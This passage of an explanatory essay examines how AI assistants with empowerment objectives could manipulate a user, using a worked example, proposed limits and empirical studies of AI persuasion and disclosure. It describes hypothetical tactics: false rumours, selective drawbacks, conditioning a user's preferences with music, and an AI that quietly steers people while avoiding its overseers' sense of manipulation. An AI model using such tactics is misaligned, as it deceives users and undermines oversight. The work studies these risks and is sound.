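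The music also does badly on this test if most of Mara's possible later selves never heard it. But the result depends on how someone chooses to weight the possibilities. In the commenter's example, one experience would move a person a full step towards caring more about cats than dogs, and no experience pushes the other way. If having it and not having it get equal weight, the person ends up half a step towards cats. In Mara's case, if the assistant could play any of fifty pieces of music or leave her in silence, and each of the 51 actions counted equally, nearly all her later selves would want bookkeeping and would vote for the music.

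Another commenter starts from how people regard their own future opinions. If you learned that next year, after studying the matter, you would think a bridge unsafe, you would have a reason to think it unsafe today. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this into a principle. It has exceptions, such as opinions you will form while drunk or deceived. The commenter calls a change of mind *legitimate* if the principle holds for it. Many people refuse heroin because they predict that they would enjoy it and want more, but don't take this as evidence that it is good for them.

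This gives sensible answers for Mara. If she heard that a trial lesson would leave her wanting to study bookkeeping, she could take that as a sign that she would like it. If she heard that weeks of well-chosen music would have the same effect, she would learn how music can influence her, but not whether she would like bookkeeping. To build this into an AI, the commenter suggests training a fast but not yet trusted system to predict what people would conclude through slower, trustworthy thinking. The commenter doesn't claim to know what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. An assistant built this way would need to learn a lot about what Mara accepts as a good reason.

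### Penalize false beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham suggest a narrower limit, a penalty on the gap between people's beliefs about one another's behaviour and the assistant's model of that behaviour. The penalty would discourage lies, and it would also reward the assistant for sharing its model with the people it describes.

The penalty works well for Mara and the neighbour, who will each enrol in pottery only if sure that the other will. The assistant incurs it by telling each that the other has already signed up, because that creates a false belief. It could instead truthfully tell them both that each is willing to enrol if the other does. If this reassures them, the class runs and their power increases by the same amount without anyone being deceived.

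Honesty causes a greater loss of power in the example of the ten potters and their shared kiln. If the assistant admits that the group wouldn't really exclude anyone for not cleaning, the potters stop cleaning, the kiln breaks, and their combined power falls by 1 bit. The penalty therefore has to exceed 1 bit. The designer also has to make it cover what people would do in situations that never arise. While everyone cleans, nobody has occasion to exclude anyone, so a penalty that compared beliefs only with actual behaviour would be zero.

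The penalty measures how far Mara's beliefs are from the assistant's model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the neighbour will drop out by Christmas, but Mara, who has known her for years, is rightly sure that she won't. The assistant would score higher by talking Mara out of a true belief. Sharing the model could also reveal things the neighbour wants to keep private.

The penalty applies to the rumour about the teacher if the teacher is one of the people in the model. It doesn't apply to false beliefs about anything else, such as how hard bookkeeping is.

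### Set rules for how her preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment* assumes that an assistant will influence people's preferences whatever it does, and tries to govern the process. The assistant pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but may choose only among plans that meet certain constraints, which the paper calls meta-preferences. Reflective endorsement is one of them. Three others bear on Mara:

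- *Inner coherence.* The assistant may not create too much conflict between layers of preference, such as passing wants, practical goals and lasting values.
- *Epistemic integrity.* In expectation, the person's factual errors about matters that shape her preferences may not grow. This must hold for each such belief separately.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences may not end up too far from where they would have been under a baseline.

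Epistemic integrity adds the honesty rule that Harms's penalty lacked. It blocks the rumour and allows the reminder. But it is strict enough to rule out a lesson that cleared up nine of Mara's misunderstandings if the lesson would probably leave her slightly more confused about one other point.

The music passes three of these four tests. It gives Mara no false beliefs. She ends up pleased with her choice, so she endorses it on reflection. It may even improve her inner coherence, if she had been torn between pottery and a wish for a better job, since the easiest way to settle a conflict between two wants is to remove one of them. That leaves bounded influence to stop the music, and this constraint works as follows:

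distance at step t = d(average preferences with the assistant, average preferences under the baseline)

Here the designer chooses the distance measure d. The distance may not exceed a limit δ at any step, and the sum of the distances over all steps may not exceed a budget B. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For a teaching assistant, the paper suggests a human tutor, who would also have changed the student. This improves on a do-nothing baseline because it lets the assistant have as much influence as we already accept from people in the same role.

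Adding up the distances, however, makes the constraint favour brief influence at the moment of decision over lasting education, the reverse of what most people would want. Suppose the distance is the change in Mara's chance of choosing pottery, δ is 0.2 and B is 3. Good advice that changes her chance by 0.2 for life uses 0.2 of the budget every day and exhausts it in fifteen days. A trick on the evening of the deadline that changes her chance by the same amount but wears off by morning uses only 0.2 in total.

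Comparing averages also misses some manipulation. If Mara has no preference among the four courses, and the assistant picks one at random and conditions her to want it, her preferences averaged over the random picks do not change. The distance is 0, even though the assistant has decided what she wants in every case.

The paper, not Mara, sets the rules it calls "meta-preferences", and it says that other choices are possible. It also admits that a no-intervention baseline is the wrong standard when a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. In such cases, somebody must decide which changes count as improvements.

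Mara could set her own rules instead. She might allow the assistant to argue with her freely but never to condition her. Or, if she wanted help learning to enjoy bookkeeping, she might ask for the music. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that consent turns much of what would be manipulation into therapy or coaching. Another replies that plenty of people agree to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them. A person who consents is predicting, from what they know about the coach, that they will welcome the changes, and their consent doesn't cover everything the coach might do.

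Her rules would also need protection, because an assistant that gains from influence also gains from persuading her to relax them. It must either treat the rules as fixed or apply the current rules to any attempt to change them. Fixing them forever would bind her to decisions she may have good reason to revise. Applying the current rules to proposed changes seems better. People do roughly this when they ask a friend to hold them to a promise unless they can explain, when sober, why they no longer want to keep it.

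The table sets out how each limit treats the three test cases, assuming that the designer makes the penalties large enough.

| Limit | Accurate reminder | False rumour about the teacher | Weeks of music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing her choice | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Penalty for changing her final values | Allows | Allows | Blocks, if the new wish is a final value |
| No reward for changing her choice | Removes the motive | Removes the motive | Removes the motive |
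| Reward for her understanding only | Encourages | Discourages | Removes the motive |
| Direction of her ideal reflection | Depends on where she would end up | Depends on where she would end up | Depends on where she would end up |
| Penalty for false beliefs about others | Allows | Blocks, if the model includes the teacher | Allows |
| Epistemic integrity | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Bounded influence | Blocks, if the shift is large | Blocks, if the shift is large | Blocks, if the shift is large |

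Some of these limits work better together. Rewarding understanding and penalizing changes to final values would handle all three cases correctly. But the assistant would still withhold stories that might make Mara kinder, and someone would have to list the things to understand and separate final values from plans.

### Rely on human judgement

Most people can recognise the rumour and the music as manipulation without a formula. A designer could therefore train an assistant on people's judgements of particular cases, or give it written rules in ordinary language to interpret. Some AI developers publish rules of this kind for their models. A rule such as "do not exploit people's weaknesses to change their minds" covers the music, the flattery and the guilt trip, and a sensible reader would not apply it to the reminder. How well the rule works depends on how well the reader judges what counts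 as exploiting a weakness.

Byrnes expects people who work on language models to find this the obvious solution, and declines to comment on whether it would work for those models. The worry is about a brain-like AI that also wants some particular outcome. If such an AI learns what counts as manipulation from human judgement and culture, and can slowly shift both, it might never break a rule. Each small step would look acceptable by the standards of the time, which earlier steps had helped to form.

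Byrnes thinks people already do something like this. Those who learn to influence others mostly make full use of the skill and describe it in flattering terms, which is why a famous manual is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Whether we call an influence counsel or manipulation tends to depend on whether we like it. An AI could likewise pursue its goal while labeling everything it did as helpful advice.

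One commenter agrees that there is no sharp line around manipulation but thinks that judgement is enough. You tell the AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to bring you the borderline cases. Suppose the AI is biased toward pink ponies. It reports that it has been describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound attractive, and you either accept this or tell it to stop. You may end up with more ponies than you would have chosen, but in a future that you like.

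A second commenter doubts that the AI would get as far as making the report. An AI that wants ponies and must avoid setting off your sense of manipulation will look for the plan that best achieves both. It may arrange for you not to ask the awkward question, or for somebody else to ask it. You would approve of each step as it happened, but object strongly if someone described the whole plan to you today. The first commenter replies that this treats the ban as an alarm to avoid setting off, whereas an AI that sincerely wanted not to manipulate you would use all its intelligence to find out whether it was doing so.

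Both commenters are right about the AI they have in mind, and an empowerment maximizer with an added rule is closer to the second commenter's. Its main goal rewards influence that widens Mara's options, and the rule is an obstacle to that goal. Judging case by case is more promising for an assistant that mainly aims to follow her instructions and treats empowerment as one consideration among others.

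Byrnes also considers making an AI bad at manipulation, like a brilliant engineer who is hopeless with people. A booking assistant could simply have no means of persuasion. It could enrol Mara, cancel courses and show the college's own descriptions, but not write any text of its own. This would block both the rumour and the reminder. Byrnes doubts that a very capable AI that talks freely would stay bad at manipulation.

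### Whether manipulation has an exact definition

Each of these limits relies at some point on a judgement that it doesn't explain. Byrnes's explanation is that our ideas of manipulation and empowerment rest on a picture of free will that doesn't match how people work, and probably have no exact definition useful for building an AI.

The argument begins with how we perceive other agents. When you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict each movement of her hand, but you can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. We explain this by saying that she *wants* the coffee. According to Byrnes, we also treat the wanting as if nothing caused it. Our own free choices also seem to come from a self that nothing else causes. When we notice a cause, we feel less free. Someone who learns that a hormone released by an empty stomach is making her want lunch may feel a little like a puppet.

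Byrnes then defines power and manipulation in these terms. A person has power when her free will can bring about what she wants. Someone has manipulated her when we trace her action back through its causes to that person's free will instead of hers. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press to Bob. If he tricks you into robbing a bank, we blame him for the robbery.

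But Mara's wish for pottery has causes too, such as a school trip, a friend's vase or a dull job. An observer who knew enough could trace any of her choices back to causes outside her. So Byrnes argues that the better an AI can model a person, the less sense it can make of the idea that she is expressing her own will. A programmer coding a web page doesn't wonder whether she is letting the page be itself. A sufficiently capable AI might come to see people the same way, as systems that respond predictably to what it does.

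People often get by with false impressions. The moon seems to follow Byrnes on an evening walk, but Byrnes could still work at NASA, where engineers plan flights with physics and ignore that impression. If an AI did the same, it would plan its dealings with people using its accurate model of them, and would discard the idea of manipulation along with the inaccurate model.

Channel capacity is precisely defined, but it ignores how Mara actually chooses, so its formula assumes that nothing causes her choices. Byrnes makes the same complaint about a related method for limiting an AI's side effects, which treats agents as free to choose and ignores what causes their decisions.

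#### Definitions without free will

Several commenters reply that the ideas don't depend on this picture. One commenter defines deception using only beliefs and preferences. A deceiver spreads falsehoods or half-truths, and someone else forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. The rumour fits this definition exactly, whether or not Mara's choices are caused, but the music doesn't, because in that case she believes nothing false.

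Another commenter defines wanting using control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats. In control theory, a system controls for something if it acts to push the error towards zero. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats a cold room, and 20 is its target regardless of who set it. Mara could want pottery in this sense whatever caused her to. Byrnes agrees that such concepts are well defined and overlap with our intuitions, but thinks it is pointless to argue about whether they are what we meant all along. A more pressing limitation for an assistant is that it could use the definition to identify Mara's target before and after the music, but not to judge whether the change was acceptable.

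The earlier argument that the parts of one mind must avoid hijacking each other is also a reply to Byrnes, because it implies that an exact notion of non-manipulation may exist. One commenter suggests what it might look like: when you plan a trip to the shop, the part of you that works out the route can choose actions such as "turn left at the light", but not "brainwash myself to want only to go to the shop". This explains well why route planning is safe, and it also applies to a booking assistant with a fixed set of buttons. It doesn't apply to an assistant that can say anything, because that assistant could use what it says to brainwash someone as well as to give directions.

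According to another comment, a mind that discovered such weaknesses in itself would repair them but stay open to evidence and argument, because it would be worse off without that openness. Attempts to influence it would then look like ordinary discussion. This suggests an attractive test, in which influence is fair if a well-informed mind would choose to remain open to it. But people can't repair themselves so easily, so Mara will still be moved by music she loves.

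In the discussion, Byrnes plays down the role of free will. His account of our intuitions was meant to make readers take seriously that manipulation might have no exact definition, since we can't assume it has one as we can with a sock. His argument rests on the failure of the alternatives. This makes his thesis more modest, and harder to refute by showing that one can talk about deception without free will. It also makes the thesis provisional, because past failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail.

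#### A compatibilist answer

Compatibilism, philosophers' long-standing answer to the claim that causes undermine freedom, is the view that people can act freely even though their decisions have causes. Whether a decision is free depends on which causes led to it and how they work. Byrnes mentions the best-known recent defender of this view, Daniel Dennett, who argued for it in a 1984 book. In a new preface in 2015, Dennett wrote that perhaps he should have told people to give up the term "free will".

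Two comments on Byrnes's post take this view. One describes the will as an appetite for what a person's reason presents to her as good. Education, culture and experience shape the will, but her actions are still hers because they come about through her own understanding. Counsel helps her see more clearly what is good, while manipulation misdirects her. The other comment says an action is most free when the most important explanation for it ends in the person's own mind rather than in her surroundings or "someone else's machinations".

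These answers remove the general worry that Mara's wish isn't hers just because it has a cause. They are less help in telling which causes would make the wish not her own. To use the first answer, an assistant would need to know what is good for her. The second depends on which explanation is the most important, and in the case of the music there are two good candidates: her love of the music, which is in her own mind, and the assistant's decision to play it.

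A compatibilist can do better by asking what the new wish depends on. Suppose that a trial lesson made Mara want to study bookkeeping. If the work had been dull, the lesson would have put her off, but the music would still have made her want it. This difference is causal and requires no uncaused self, and a more accurate model of Mara would make it easier to detect. So Byrnes seems to be wrong that the idea of manipulation must make less sense the better one can predict a person.

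The test also rules out the rumour, which would have turned Mara against pottery however long the teacher meant to stay, and it allows the reminder. It works less well when the assistant selects among honest lessons. An assistant that can predict Mara's response to every honest lesson can pick the one with the liveliest teacher and the most interesting accounts. Her new wish would then depend both on what bookkeeping is like and on which part of it the assistant chose to show her.

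## Test assistants in use

Even if a formula rewards steering Mara, a real assistant may not learn to steer her. Training is imprecise, and the assistant may never come across the lies that would raise its score. Researchers have trained an assistant with an empowerment objective and measured how useful it is. Others have measured how ordinary assistants influence people's choices. No published study seems to have measured how an assistant with an empowerment objective influences people's choices.

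### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a method called Empower, which teaches a language model to suggest code that a programmer can accept or reject. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The training examples come from finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
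2. Have a language model estimate how probable the text after the cut is, given the text before it.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

The link to effective empowerment is an inequality:

I(next word; later text) ≤ H(next word)

If the programmer's next word is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so it can carry little information about what follows. The programmer therefore gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable word, such as the name of a variable, may also matter very little.

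According to the paper's abstract, the method needs only "offline examples of human-written text". In the experiments, however, a language model wrote the solutions to the 4,138 programming problems in the training data. This probably matters little for routine code, but it would matter more for letters or plans, where people's choices may differ from a model's.

The researchers first tested Empower with another language model playing the programmer. Empower raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained without the probability threshold. The researchers then recruited 18 people, who worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants: Empower and an untrained version of the same model, limited to short suggestions. The participants didn't know which assistant was which.

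| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| People who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The 78 per cent is 14 of 18 people. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 14 would have picked Empower about 1.5 per cent of the time. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. The study is small, but it is reasonable evidence that programmers prefer an assistant that says less.

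The study did not measure how the programmers formed their choices. The acceptance rate comes closest, but a programmer may accept a suggestion because she was about to type it, or because she saw it and dropped her own plan. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to ask what she planned before the suggestion appeared. The programmers' goal was also fixed, since they all had to write code that passed the same tests.

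Empower also differs from the assistants in the earlier calculations, which choose whatever message most increases Mara's future score. It learns by imitating predictable text, so its training never rewards it for discovering that a lie works. This probably makes it safer than a true maximizer, but the safety comes from imitation rather than the empowerment objective.

The threshold matters too. Suppose Mara is typing "Please enrol me in", and the model gives pottery a 70 per cent chance and each other course 10 per cent. The threshold in the simulations was about 80 per cent, so a training example would stop before the course name, which leaves the decision to her. In the study with people, the threshold was about 6 per cent, so the example would include whichever course she wrote, and the assistant would learn to fill in her choice for her.

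### Disempowerment in everyday conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looks at an assistant that people already use. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Their definition of disempowerment depends partly on what a person values, which a transcript rarely reveals, so they mostly rated the *potential* for it and divided this into three kinds:

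- *Reality distortion.* The assistant could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against him.
- *Value judgement distortion.* Someone asks the assistant to make moral judgements for her, such as whether she is a good person.
- *Action distortion.* Someone hands over a decision or action that depends on his values, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

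Language models rated each kind from "none" to "severe". In a validation set, more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1 per cent in those about software development.

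They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and most of them showed no regret. In 0.018 per cent, people had acted against their values. Some had sent messages the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

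Little of this resembles the lie about Mara's friends. The assistant distorted people's beliefs mainly by agreeing emphatically with what they already thought, and many people asked it to tell them what to do. Whether that is manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation, and several of the accounts define it partly by why the assistant agreed. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not have detected flattery that works over months.

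In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where people had made judgements or taken actions against their own values, probably because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases. Williams and colleagues had shown with simulated users that training on this kind of feedback can teach a model to manipulate.

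Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers tested whether one such model favours disempowering replies. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-rated one from increasingly large subsets. The share of selected replies that were disempowering stayed roughly level as the subsets grew; it would have risen if the model favoured them. Although this preference model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, it did not reliably discourage disempowerment.

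The researchers suggest adding empowerment to the training signal, but by empowerment they mean accurate beliefs and actions that fit a person's values. Channel capacity and effective empowerment measure neither. The results are a reason to be dissatisfied with training on approval, but not evidence that an assistant that maximizes capacity would do better.

### A benchmark for steering

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support human agency. For each behaviour, one model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users and another scored the replies.

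The test closest to manipulation is "Avoid Value Manipulation", in which the user states an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and faces a choice between it and a conventional benefit such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. An empowerment maximizer would have a motive to do this, because money usually widens a person's options.

The average score was 42.1 per cent. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2 per cent, and Anthropic's lowest, at 25.1 per cent, even though Anthropic's did best overall across the six behaviours. The order was very different on "Defer Important Decisions", which tests whether a model leaves a major life decision to the user, with Anthropic's models scoring 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. The average for correcting a false statement in a user's message was 39.6 per cent. An assistant that does not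 try to change people's values may still make their decisions for them or leave their mistakes uncorrected.

A low score on the first test doesn't establish manipulation, since an assistant that points out how much money the palindromes would cost may be giving sound advice. A high score may only mean that the model does what it is told, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. People also disagree about these cases. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so the scores may not describe the assistants people use now.

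### Whether AI changes what people choose

To measure whether an assistant changes people's choices, which benchmarks can't do, researchers have to assign people at random to different assistants and record what they do.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to receive. Unknown to most of them, the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, 61.2 per cent did, and fewer than a quarter of those people reported noticing any bias.

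The chatbots succeeded most often when they sounded wary of the other books or described them flatly. This resembles Mara's case, in which the assistant mentions only the drawbacks of pottery. The link between these tactics and success is a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. They gave another version the same hidden aim but did not tell it to use such tactics, and they told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards, which were also one-sided.

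On policy and investment, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. People who had talked to either version about investment were also more likely to put their own bonus money into the fund they had settled on. The results on health were mixed. On policy, the first version used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies and the second in 8.8 per cent, but the two did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people. Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor way to estimate influence.

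*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with an adviser, and the rest decided without advice. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give.

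These experiments tested what models do when someone tells them to persuade or asks them for advice. None of the models aimed to maximize anyone's empowerment. The large effects make it plausible that an assistant with that aim *could* steer people if its training led it to try.

### What disclosure changes

If an influence depends on people not knowing about it, telling them should weaken it. Four experiments from 2026 tested this and got very different results.

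In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

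Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books for one group and warned them that the chatbot would promote some products. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and others also saw the chatbot's aim and actual instructions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Half of them saw manipulative replies flagged during the conversation and could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it.

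| Experiment | What people learned | Influence without disclosure | Influence with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books were sponsored | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That the content was AI-generated | Attitudes moved 12.6 points out of 100 | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also the aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
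| Smith and colleagues | Which tactics it was using, and why | Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 | 3.3 points |

The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. The labels that had little effect either told people what they already knew or gave only a general warning. Even without a label, nearly everyone in the policy experiment knew they were talking to an AI. People resisted much more when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do and how.

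That kind of disclosure is hard to provide outside a laboratory. Smith and colleagues could name each tactic because their chatbot recorded its plan before it replied. When they asked a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

In all four experiments, people received the labels or warnings before or during the conversation. Disclosure afterwards would test whether people stand by a choice they have already made. Salvi and colleagues come closest to this test. After people had picked a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. They then learned which books were sponsored and made that decision again. In the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. Most people who had chosen to keep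 the book did so again. But they could only swap it for a dollar, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have picked a different book.

### A test with a second choice

A fuller test would let people make the whole choice again. It could work like this for an assistant with an empowerment objective:

1. Before the test begins, work out which option the objective favours, and write it down.
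2. Assign people at random to read neutral information about every option or to talk to the assistant.
3. Let everyone make a real choice, and record it.
4. Tell the people who talked to the assistant what it was trying to achieve, which methods it used and what it left out.
5. Offer everyone the same choice again, at no cost.

The group with neutral information also chooses twice because some people change their minds without any disclosure. A third group could talk to the same model with a different objective, to separate the effect of the empowerment objective from the effect of talking to an assistant.

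Suppose the options are Mara's four courses and the objective favours bookkeeping. The following numbers are invented. There are 200 people in each of two groups. Bookkeeping attracts 40 per cent of those who read the neutral information and 55 per cent of those who talk to the assistant, a difference of 15 points. The standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.049

which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 25 points. The assistant almost certainly changed some people's choices, but its effect could be small or very large.

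After the disclosure, the 55 per cent falls to 44 while the other group stays at 40, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 4. The interval for the remaining gap runs from about −6 to 14 points, so there might be no lasting effect. With the same percentages, each group would need about 1,200 people for the interval to exclude zero.

The 11 points don't directly measure manipulation either, because some people may reject a good choice out of resentment at having been influenced. In the book experiment, the fall after the debriefing was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that the debriefing itself put some of them off. A designer could check for this by adding a group that receives only sound advice and is then told just as frankly how the assistant chose it. If bookkeeping also lost 11 points in that group, resentment would explain the loss better than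 manipulation.

### Why a choice that survives may still be unfair

The assistant may have unfairly influenced some of the people who make up the remaining 4 points, even though they know what it did and still want bookkeeping. Several of the ways of getting Mara into bookkeeping could pass this test.

Telling Mara about the guilt trip may change nothing, because she saw what the assistant was doing the first time and gave in anyway. She may also still want to study bookkeeping after learning that the music implanted the desire, just as some of the cinema audience in Colburn's example might still crave ice cream after learning about the hidden advertisements.

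People also build on a choice once they have made it. By the time Mara learns that her friends never enrolled in bookkeeping, she may have told her family about the course and started to look forward to it. She may have real reasons to stay, but she has them because of the lie. The readers who kept their books may have been in the same position, since a chatbot had talked many of them into a book that the researchers had picked at random to promote.

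Disclosing the assistant's methods doesn't always work. If the assistant writes the disclosure, it can make those methods sound harmless. Even an honest designer may not know which sentence changed Mara's mind.

After the second choice, the researchers could also ask people what they would choose if bookkeeping led to only two jobs instead of eight. Those who chose it for the jobs should mostly lose interest, while those who came to want it through the music might not. This would be only rough evidence, because people are poor at predicting their own choices and someone may have good reasons for wanting bookkeeping that have nothing to do with jobs. The question also wouldn't reveal whether an assistant had told people only true things about the jobs and nothing about what they might enjoy in pottery. The researchers would have to supply those missing facts before offering the choice again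 to find that out.
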